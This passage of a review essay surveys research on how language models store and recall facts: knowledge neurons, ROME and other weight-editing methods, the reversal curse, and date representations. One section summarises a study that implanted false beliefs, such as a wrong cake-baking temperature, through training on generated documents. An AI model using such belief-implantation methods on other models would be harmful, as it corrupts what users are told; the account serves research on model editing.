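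Superposition could explain why the baseball neuron that Google DeepMind found also responded to the word "External". If a neuron that helps produce Lovelace's birth year also helps with hundreds of unrelated features, it isn't a record of her birth. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons could respond to several things for other reasons.

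Interference should also make recall worsen gradually, with no sharp line between facts a model has and facts it lacks. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested a similar idea on references to scholarly work. Across 16 models, a smooth S-shaped curve based on model size and how often a topic appears in training data accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in recall. This result fits interference, but other explanations could produce a similar curve.

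### Facts, grammar and arithmetic

If facts come out of the same computation as everything else, the methods that find facts should also find other abilities. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with grammar. Other researchers had developed a method for tracing a fact, such as a country's capital, to a handful of "knowledge neurons". Niu and colleagues applied it to BERT's choice between singular and plural words and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Changing such neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed the model's top answer.

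Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns in how words appear together, which they do not consider knowledge. One could accept their experiment but reject that conclusion, since a model might store grammatical and factual associations in the same way. But the result shows that finding influential neurons isn't enough to prove that a model has a special store for facts.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question by removing part of a model's weights. Loss curvature is how sharply the training penalty rises as the weights shift in a particular direction. Directions the model uses for many kinds of text have high curvature on average, while a direction that matters only for one memorised passage may have high curvature for that passage but is nearly flat when averaged over all the text.

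The researchers split MLP matrices in three layers of OLMo-2 7B into components and removed those with the lowest average curvature, keeping enough to preserve 60 percent of the total curvature in each matrix. They then compared the edited model with the original on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
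| Closed-book questions, answered from the weights | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The contrast between open-book and closed-book questions favours the storage view. The edited model could still answer open-book questions by finding the answer in a supplied text, but it was worse at closed-book questions, which required it to produce facts from its weights. Recalling facts therefore depends partly on weights that many other abilities don't need. Accuracy fell most on rarer facts. It dropped by 78 percent on companies' chief executives but barely changed on some of the most common kinds of fact.

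The arithmetic result makes this harder to interpret. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. If arithmetic is a clear case of computation, damage from this edit is not a reliable sign of stored facts.

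However, arithmetic may itself rest on memorised pieces. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete short sums such as "226 − 68 =". They found neurons that respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The model answers 158 because many neurons, responding to different patterns, each raise that number's score a little. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the model's accuracy, and 91 percent of these fitted a recognisable rule of this sort.

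Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and distinguish it from both memorising every sum and following a general algorithm. Yet they describe each neuron as a key and a value, the same way the storage view describes facts. In their account, a model computes a subtraction by adding up stored rules, much as the model Chughtai and colleagues studied finds Italy by adding up partial evidence. Merullo and colleagues leave open the possibility that the removed components instead contained a precise mechanism for calculation, and other work has found more systematic circuits for addition. Merullo and colleagues' experiment therefore separates widely shared weights from narrowly used ones more clearly than it separates computing from remembering.

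### Distributed storage is still storage

Defenders of the storage view can accept nearly all of this evidence, because a memory does not need a separate place for each item, as the hand-built matrix for Lovelace and Turing showed. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, similarly prove that a small transformer can answer every question in an artificial recall task if the number of weights in either its attention or its MLP layer grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The facts can be stored in either part or split between them.

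Beckmann argues that the association between Michael Jordan and basketball remains in the weights while the model is processing something else, where the right input can trigger it. Beckmann compares this to a belief that a person holds without thinking about it.

Some evidence also suggests sharper localisation. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons tied to particular people and places in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one of these neurons could make the model lose access to facts about a single subject, and activating one was often enough to make the model produce such facts. The neurons also responded to alternative names, misspellings and other languages. The effects were weaker in the other six models. These neurons may identify the subject and give access to facts stored elsewhere, rather than hold the facts themselves.

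The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how separate the stored associations are. The strongest versions of the two views lead to different expectations:

| Test | Separate stored associations | Sums of shared contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one date | Other facts should stay the same | Answers that use the same weights should change too |
| Rewording the question | The answer should stay the same if the person and relation are clear | The answer may change, because different words add different support |
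| Asking about an unknown person | No date should stand out, unless the name resembles a stored one | A typical date for that kind of person may stand out |

A distributed memory could fall anywhere between these columns, depending on how much its associations overlap. An engineer could edit it almost like a database if they barely overlap, but with heavy overlap it would behave much like the sum of shared contributions, even though every fact in it came from training text.

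## Whether one fact can be changed without changing others

To find out how far stored facts overlap, researchers can change one and see what else changes. Philosophers were already discussing a version of this test in 1990, using networks small enough to draw on a page.

### A network with no separate item for each fact

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some neural networks contain no separate item for each thing they have learned. They contrasted these networks with the everyday view of the mind, in which someone can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They called this view propositional modularity, meaning that beliefs are separate states, each with a meaning and each able to play its own part in causing what a person thinks or does.

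Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, to judge whether 16 statements were true, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training it judged all 16 correctly, and it also accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. Every judgement used many of the network's connections, each of which also helped with many other statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one statement played a part in a judgement. They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new statement.

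Ramsey and colleagues also considered the reply that a network might store its statements separately in some way that nobody has noticed. A word processor, similarly, may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the addresses can delete that sentence and no other. They conceded that finding such storage in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to critics to show that this was likely.

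A small example shows that facts can share every weight and still be edited separately. Suppose a memory has two weights and stores birth years as years after 1800, so Lovelace's is 15 and Alan Turing's is 112. Lovelace's key is (0.6, 0.8) and Turing's is (−0.8, 0.6). The memory produces a date by multiplying each number in the key by the corresponding weight and adding the results.

| | Weights | Lovelace | Turing |
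|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (−80.6, 79.2) | 15 | 112 |
| After adding (0.6, 0.8) | (−80, 80) | 16 | 112 |

Both weights help produce both dates, and the edit changes both weights, but only Lovelace's date changes, because the two keys are at right angles. If the keys had a similarity of 0.6, the same edit would also add 0.6 to Turing's date. Whether editing one fact changes another therefore depends on how much their keys overlap, not on how many weights they share. Comparing Network A with Network B could not show this, because a second training run may change far more than the new fact requires.

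### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this kind of edit in real language models. They first used causal tracing to look for the layers that matter most to the model's prediction. For example, they saved the model's internal vectors as it read "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle". They then ran the model again with random noise added to the starting vectors for "The Space Needle", and put back one saved vector at a time to measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

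Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject, and that changing one of these layers should be enough to change a fact.

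Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a larger version of the two-weight memory. To get the key, k\*, they run the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name, and average the activity of the layer's neurons at the last token. To get the value, v\*, they search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer while disturbing its continuations of "[subject] is a" as little as possible. They then change the matrix:

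new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Wk\* is what the matrix currently returns for the subject, so v\* − Wk\* is the correction needed. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the change small in directions that other keys use heavily. The division makes the new matrix return exactly v\* for k\*. In the two-weight example, C has no effect because the keys are at right angles. The correction is 16 − 15 = 1, and the formula adds (0.6, 0.8), as in the table. "Rank-one" means that the change is a single column multiplied by a single row, although it can alter every number in the matrix.

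Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. The figures are percentages of cases.

| Test | GPT-2 XL before | GPT-2 XL after | GPT-J before | GPT-J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer is more probable than the true one | 22.2 | 100.0 | 16.3 | 99.9 |
| The same, with the prompt reworded | 24.7 | 96.4 | 18.6 | 99.1 |
| For similar subjects, the true answer is still more probable | 78.1 | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.9 |

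In one example, Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model described Curie as a physician in several contexts, but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Two other editing methods changed Millikan's field to medicine too. ROME's results were strong for 2022, but Meng and colleagues noted that they had not investigated numerical knowledge, so the results may not apply to dates. The same group later developed MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

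### Edits also work where tracing finds little

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J stated correctly. They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the fact's tracing effect at that layer.

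Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Some layers are easier to edit than others, but tracing a fact does not help one choose between them. ROME achieved over 96 percent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer they tested except the last. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where knowing the location ought to help more, but tracing results were still of very little use in predicting success.

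Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because the residual stream is a running sum, an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. For example, if the existing layers together favour 1815 over 1816 by 5 points, an edit that adds 8 points to 1816 will change the answer and leave all the support for 1815 in place. Hochman and colleagues found several working routes to the same fact, and they similarly suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary step, which may not be where the model stores the fact.

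### Facts that should change and facts that should not

Suppose an edit moves Lovelace's birth from 10 December 1815 to the same day in 1805. Her age at death should then change from 36 to 46, but her mother's name should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to test for such consequences. It covers birth dates but does not directly test stated ages. The results include only successful edits, and only test questions for which the model had given the relevant facts correctly before the edit. The table shows average percentage accuracy for GPT-2 XL.

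| What should happen after the edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by a rule change too (a new mother means new siblings) | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Questions that pass through the edited fact get a new answer (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Unaffected facts about the same subject stay the same | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Larger models did better, but average accuracy across all the tests and models was only 38 to 66 percent. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, beat ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights.

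The first two rows show that a model can give the same age after its stored birth year is edited. This is a serious practical fault, but it is consistent with separate storage. A database with a column for age at death will also keep returning 36 after someone changes the date of birth, unless the software calculates the age from the dates. We would expect implied facts to update automatically only if the model worked them out from the edited fact.

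The third row is harder to reconcile with separate storage, because it shows that edits damaged facts they were not meant to change. One reason may be that ROME's formula takes the key from the subject's name and not from the question, so the edited layer returns the altered vector whenever the name appears. The search for v\* limits the damage only for the prompt "[subject] is a". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that edited models often gave the new answer even when the question was negated, which a direct link from the name to the new answer could also explain. For example, after an edit to Ada Lovelace's birth year, such a model might complete "Ada Lovelace was not born in" with the new year.

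### Stricter tests and newer methods

The early success rates were also too high because of how researchers measured them. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while scoring the later ones. If the target is "10 December 1816", the model is given "10 December" before it is tested on the year, even if it would have begun its own answer differently. Many tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any errors that followed.

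Yang and colleagues used editing methods to correct answers that models had actually got wrong, then let the models answer freely. In Llama 2 7B, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5 percent, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. Results varied widely: ROME succeeded 58.5 percent of the time and MEMIT 55.2 percent, but GRACE succeeded only 1.2 percent of the time, mainly because it produced errors after the right answer. Each of these edits was made separately to a fresh copy of the model. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in succession to the same model, average success fell to about 10 percent, a decline that would not occur when correcting 1,000 entries in a database.

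Edits can also fail when a model reasons before answering. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit to a model that reads both images and text, meant to make it identify a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit scored almost perfectly under teacher forcing. When the model reasoned freely, it identified the real library, explicitly rejected the edited fact and gave the original answer. This is a single example, but we would expect this result if edits add a new answer without removing the information that supports the old one.

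The most thorough changes have come from further training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then checked whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Edits by AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME, mostly failed these tests. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break the detailed background story for each false fact into single-sentence edits.

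Training the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the false claim as true often made the model accept it. The model usually kept the claim even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues also had to mark the generated documents with a tag and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. So a model can absorb a changed fact quite deeply, but this method worked by retraining the model on a lot of text, without finding where it held the old fact.

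Garcia and colleagues got much cleaner edits by training a small one-layer transformer to use a fixed MLP layer as its store of which author wrote which book. To edit the facts, they built a new MLP layer from the revised list and swapped it in. When they changed 10 percent of the facts, this method scored 0.999, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, on a combined measure of whether edits worked, carried over to rewordings and left other facts unchanged. It also barely affected predictions of other text. A transformer can therefore have an almost perfectly editable fact store, but nobody has shown that an ordinary pretrained model has a layer that can be replaced this way. The method also requires rebuilding the whole list to change any part of it.

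### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit proves that changing particular weights is enough to change an answer. It also proves that a transformer can store an association in its weights, since the edit changed nothing else. But the original fact may have been stored in different weights or in a different form.

The network that learned addition modulo 113 shows why. Someone could add a neuron to it that responds only to 55 + 71 and changes the answer from 13 to 14. The network would then store that one answer but still calculate every other sum by adding angles, and the edit would not show that it had ever stored 13. Similarly, ROME could store a birth year for Lovelace in a model whether the model had previously looked the year up or assembled it from many contributions. Failed edits are inconclusive too, because a poor method could damage facts that a better one would leave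 intact.

After one ROME edit, similar subjects mostly kept their own answers, while other facts about the edited subject often changed. The tests behind these two results are not strictly comparable, because the first compares the probabilities of two answers and the second checks the text that the model produces. Still, together they suggest that training makes a model's facts about Lovelace overlap more with one another than with its facts about Turing. That is more separation between facts than Ramsey and colleagues saw in Network A, but much less than a database has.

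## Whether a stored fact can be reached from every question about it

A database program can search the same table in either direction. The query in the first section started from Lovelace's name and returned her date of birth. This one starts from the date and returns the name:

```
SELECT first_name, last_name FROM person
WHERE date_of_birth = '1815-12-10';
```

Both queries read the same row, so nobody has to enter the fact twice. The program can search any column, though an index on the date column makes searching by date faster. If a language model stored facts in a similar way, it should also be able to reach each fact from any question about it.

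### Facts that models hold but cannot recall

Suppose a model cannot say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). The model may never have learned this, or it may have learned it from text about Oasis and be unable to reach it from a question about the club. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as the same error. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish the two cases.

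WikiProfile is a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object, and the subject is whichever of the two the article mentions first. A direct question asks for the object, and a reverse question asks for the subject. One of the facts is about the Scottish band Love and Money.

| Test | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
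| Question in context | The same passage, followed by a question about the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the first two tests, which resemble its training text. It counts as known only if the model passes all four questions without the passage. The model answers each question eight times and passes if more than half of the gradable answers are right. Calderon and colleagues ran the first two tests without thinking and the other four both with and without it. They collected over 4 million answers from 13 models. The table shows the percentage of facts in each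 category for five of the models.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Newer models have since replaced the ones at the top of the table. In GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 26 to 34 percent of all the facts were encoded but not known without thinking, and 11 to 12 percent were encoded but not known even with thinking. Larger models mainly encoded more facts. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85 to 23 percent, while the share encoded but never recalled rose from 13 to 32 percent.

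Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each test independently, it would encode 99 percent of the facts and know only 66 percent. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Some of the gap would remain even if knowing a fact required only answering both direct questions correctly, because GPT-5 failed at least one of them for 17 percent of the facts it had encoded.

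Rewording a question made no statistically significant difference to the success rate in any of 104 comparisons. We would expect this if the model stores separate associations, although overall success rates could be similar even if only one wording worked for some facts.

A fact's popularity mattered much more. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. But it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and only 63.3 percent from the least-viewed. For these facts, then, the main problem was recall rather than a lack of capacity in the weights. The result may not extend to facts too obscure for Wikipedia, which a model may never have encoded.

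### Whether "encoded" facts are really stored

A model might complete a passage correctly by working out the answer from the rest of the text. For example, a passage that gives Lovelace's date of death and her age at death leaves only two possible birth years. The WikiProfile passages average 116 words, which gives a capable model many clues. If models did this often, the benchmark would count derived facts as stored ones.

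As precautions, Calderon and colleagues used a model to select facts whose answers were hard to guess from the passage, and cut off each passage before the answer appeared. They turned off thinking so the models being tested could not write out a chain of inferences. They also repeated the analysis with a pass mark of 99 percent instead of 50, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

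The stricter pass mark rules out lucky guesses but not inferences that a model makes reliably, and a model can combine some facts without writing anything down. Gemma 3 1B, a small model, received the same passages and encoded only 14 percent of the facts, so the passages did not simply give the answers away. A stronger model could still infer more from them because it knows more about the subject, so it seems safer to treat the 95 to 98 percent as an upper estimate of the share of these facts that the models had stored directly.

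### The reversal curse

GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when asked direct questions, but 74 percent when asked reverse ones. Earlier models had much more trouble with reverse questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They worded each fact in 30 ways, always keeping the name and description in the same order.

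When the training text gave the description before the name, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the training text gave the name first, it could supply the description 50 percent of the time and the name zero percent of the time. In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned even a weak association. But if the prompt contained the fact, models could reverse it easily.

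This happens because of how models learn. Training on "Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December 1815" makes the date more probable after the name, but the model doesn't have to predict the name from the date, because the name comes first. The two-weight memory in the previous section has a similar limit. Multiplying Lovelace's key by the weights gives 15, but so would multiplying many other keys, so the year isn't enough to identify Lovelace.

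Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, it named the parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order of the names had appeared in GPT-4's training text.

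Later work supports the word-order explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models could understand inverse relations, and that they were almost equally accurate in both directions when the training text included both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained models on text with its word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to questions asked in the reverse direction.

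These remedies seem to give a model two separate entries for a fact, one for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models after training that made reverse questions easier. It found little sign of a single representation that served both directions, and the evidence was more consistent with separate ones.

Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that models hold the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and were easier for 9 of the 13 models. But a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk includes "Oasis" among the options, so a model could start from that name and use its ordinary association from Oasis to the club. We would therefore also expect these results if the association ran only one way.

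### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found to be encoded but not directly known, compared with less than 20 percent of those not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

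When they used thinking, the models trained to do so gave the right answer in more of their eight attempts. This suggests that thinking does more than make answers more varied, which would raise the chance that one of them is right. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. The questions also don't require a chain of reasoning, since each concerns a single fact.

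Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause by changing what a model wrote before its answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Mary Engle Pennington was inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, it answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although in its thinking it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. The researchers then replaced the thinking with "Let me think." repeated to about the same length, and the model still answered 2018. When they included the phrase only once, the model got the year wrong again.

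Such filler raised the model's accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to run its layers before answering. On the first set, accuracy improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined. A database query, by contrast, returns the same row however much text comes before it.

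Meaningful text helped more than filler. Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking turned off, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking turned on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from this list, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

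They call this factual priming, meaning that related facts make the right answer easier to retrieve. Across both sets of questions, short lists of facts worked considerably better than filler of similar length. The Nepal example may have a simpler explanation, since a list of the first nine kings leads naturally to the tenth. Either way, the experiment fits both views of recall. Related facts could bring a query closer to the right key, or they could be among many contributions that are summed, adding support for the right answer.

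Thinking can also help with reverse questions by turning them into direct ones. A model asked which mathematician was born on 10 December 1815 could list mathematicians born around then, such as George Boole, Karl Weierstrass and Ada Lovelace, and recall each one's birthday from the name. Gekhman and colleagues found that models often list candidate answers while thinking, but they did not test this explanation for reverse questions.

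The related facts may be wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking. When all the facts were correct, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time on the first set of questions and 71.1 percent on the second. When at least one fact was wrong, it was right 26.4 and 32.2 percent of the time. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the thinking and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

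Models may not yet use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved their recall.

### Using a date the model already knows

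A database can check whether someone was born in an even month by reading the date and applying a simple rule. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could do the same with invented people like those in their capacity experiments. Because they wrote all the biographies, they knew the training text did not contain the answers.

The way the biographies were written affected how well a model could answer questions about them. When each of 100,000 people had only one biography, with its sentences always in the same order, a model that then trained on questions about half the people could correctly answer only 9.7 percent of questions about the other half. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, it correctly answered over 96 percent. Varied text appears to tie each fact more closely to the person's name, and not just to the words before it.

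A model that can state a full date may fail to give part of it on its own. Some models correctly gave a birthday such as "October 2, 1996" but could not give the year alone. The training text always put the month and day before the year, so the models had learned to produce the year after those tokens.

For the next tests, Allen-Zhu and Li used a model that could state nearly everyone's birth date. They trained it on example questions about some people and tested it on questions about others. The table shows its percentage accuracy when it answered immediately and when it first wrote down the relevant facts, such as "October".

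| Question | Chance | At once, 10,000 people in training | Facts first, 10,000 | At once, 50,000 | Facts first, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Which of two people has a birthday in a later month? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 87.7 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Which of two people studied the higher-ranked subject? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 88.8 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

The difficulty is retrieving a fact from the weights and using it before writing it down. Once the model has written "October", every layer can use that token when it calculates the next one. A shortage of examples is an unlikely cause, since 10,000 should be far more than enough to learn to classify 12 months. The rule itself isn't the difficulty either, since GPT-4 could say at once whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even.

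Writing facts down did not help the model with the reverse task, finding a person from a date. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question included all of the person's other details and asked only for a first name. It improved only when the training biographies put some of these details before the name. The model also had little chance of guessing suitable candidates, because an invented person's date did not suggest a particular name. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot serve as databases. That is fair for these small models but too strong for current ones, which answer many reverse questions about real people and events.

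A model can get around its difficulty recalling text backward if the text has something like record numbers. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 percent of the time. Given a Bible verse, it could write down the verse's number, such as 9:5, subtract one and recall 9:4. The numbers appear both before and after verses in the many copies of the Bible online, so a model can learn to recall a verse from its number or the number from the verse.

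Questions that combine two stored facts are harder still. To find the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, a database would look up the director, Martin Scorsese, in one table and his birth year, 1942, in another. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on four kinds of two-step task, including finding the birth year of a book's author. Even when Llama 3 405B could answer both steps separately, it failed to combine them 39 percent of the time. The failure rate was 49 percent for GPT-4o but 18 percent for o4-mini, which could reason before answering.

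Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined the internal states of a smaller Llama 3 model when it answered correctly. At each layer, they converted the residual stream into a ranking of tokens and looked for the intermediate answer. When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appeared first and the Spanish word later. For the film question, they detected no trace of the director before the birth year appeared. Intermediate answers tended to be fainter in tasks where a single matrix could map the starting vector fairly directly to the final answer.

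The model may therefore have learned a direct association between some films and years, or it may have represented the director in a form this method cannot read. If the association is direct, editing Scorsese's birth year would not change it. This could be one reason the edits Cohen and colleagues tested so often left dependent answers unchanged.

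## How models represent and calculate years, months and days

Dates lie on a scale, so a model can have approximate information about them. Lovelace was born in 1815, so 1816 is wrong by a year and 1915 by a century. Approximate information makes little sense for most of the facts in the previous sections. For example, companies have no natural order, so if a model names the wrong owner of Beats Music, its answer is no closer to the truth than any other wrong company.

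A database program can sort dates, or list everyone born before 1820, because its designers defined an order for dates. Nobody defines that order for a language model, so it has to learn from text that 1815 falls between 1814 and 1816.

### Months on a circle, years on a curve

Much of this order could come from a simple property of text, which is that words for nearby times tend to occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out what follows from it. They measure the association between two words by comparing how often the words occur together, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

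M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and it lies between −2 and 2. Programs such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, learn vectors whose products roughly match the values of M.

The association between two months depends mostly on how far apart they are, so January and February are about as closely associated as November and December. Karkada and colleagues prove that this pattern puts the months' vectors on a circle. A smaller example with invented figures for the four seasons shows why.

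| Pair | Frequency compared with chance | M |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and spring | 3 times as often | 1 |
| Spring and summer | The same | 0 |
| Spring and autumn | One third as often | −1 |

If the other seasons follow the same pattern, the vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter reproduce every value. For example, the dot product of spring and autumn is 1×(−1) + 0×0 = −1. The four vectors lie evenly spaced on a circle in calendar order, although no sentence had to state that order. Any other vectors that fit the values exactly form the same shape, perhaps rotated or reflected.

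In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found a median angle of 31 degrees between neighboring months in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Months spaced evenly around a circle would be 30 degrees apart. The interval between two months accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how closely they were associated. Both research groups had to treat "may" separately because it is also a common verb. Language models can use context to tell the month from the verb.

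The years from 1700 to 2020 follow a similar rule, but they don't repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open curve. The curve's main directions change slowly with time and give the approximate period, while smaller ripples help distinguish neighboring years. A weighted sum of a vector's entries can recover the year, and it becomes more precise as it includes more of the ripples. The curve also has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss. Karkada and colleagues proved these results only for simple word vectors, but they found the same shapes inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

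They then removed the direct evidence about the order of the months by setting the association between every pair of months to zero in their Wikipedia statistics, which covered 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order when each word had a vector of 1,000 numbers. Other words supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

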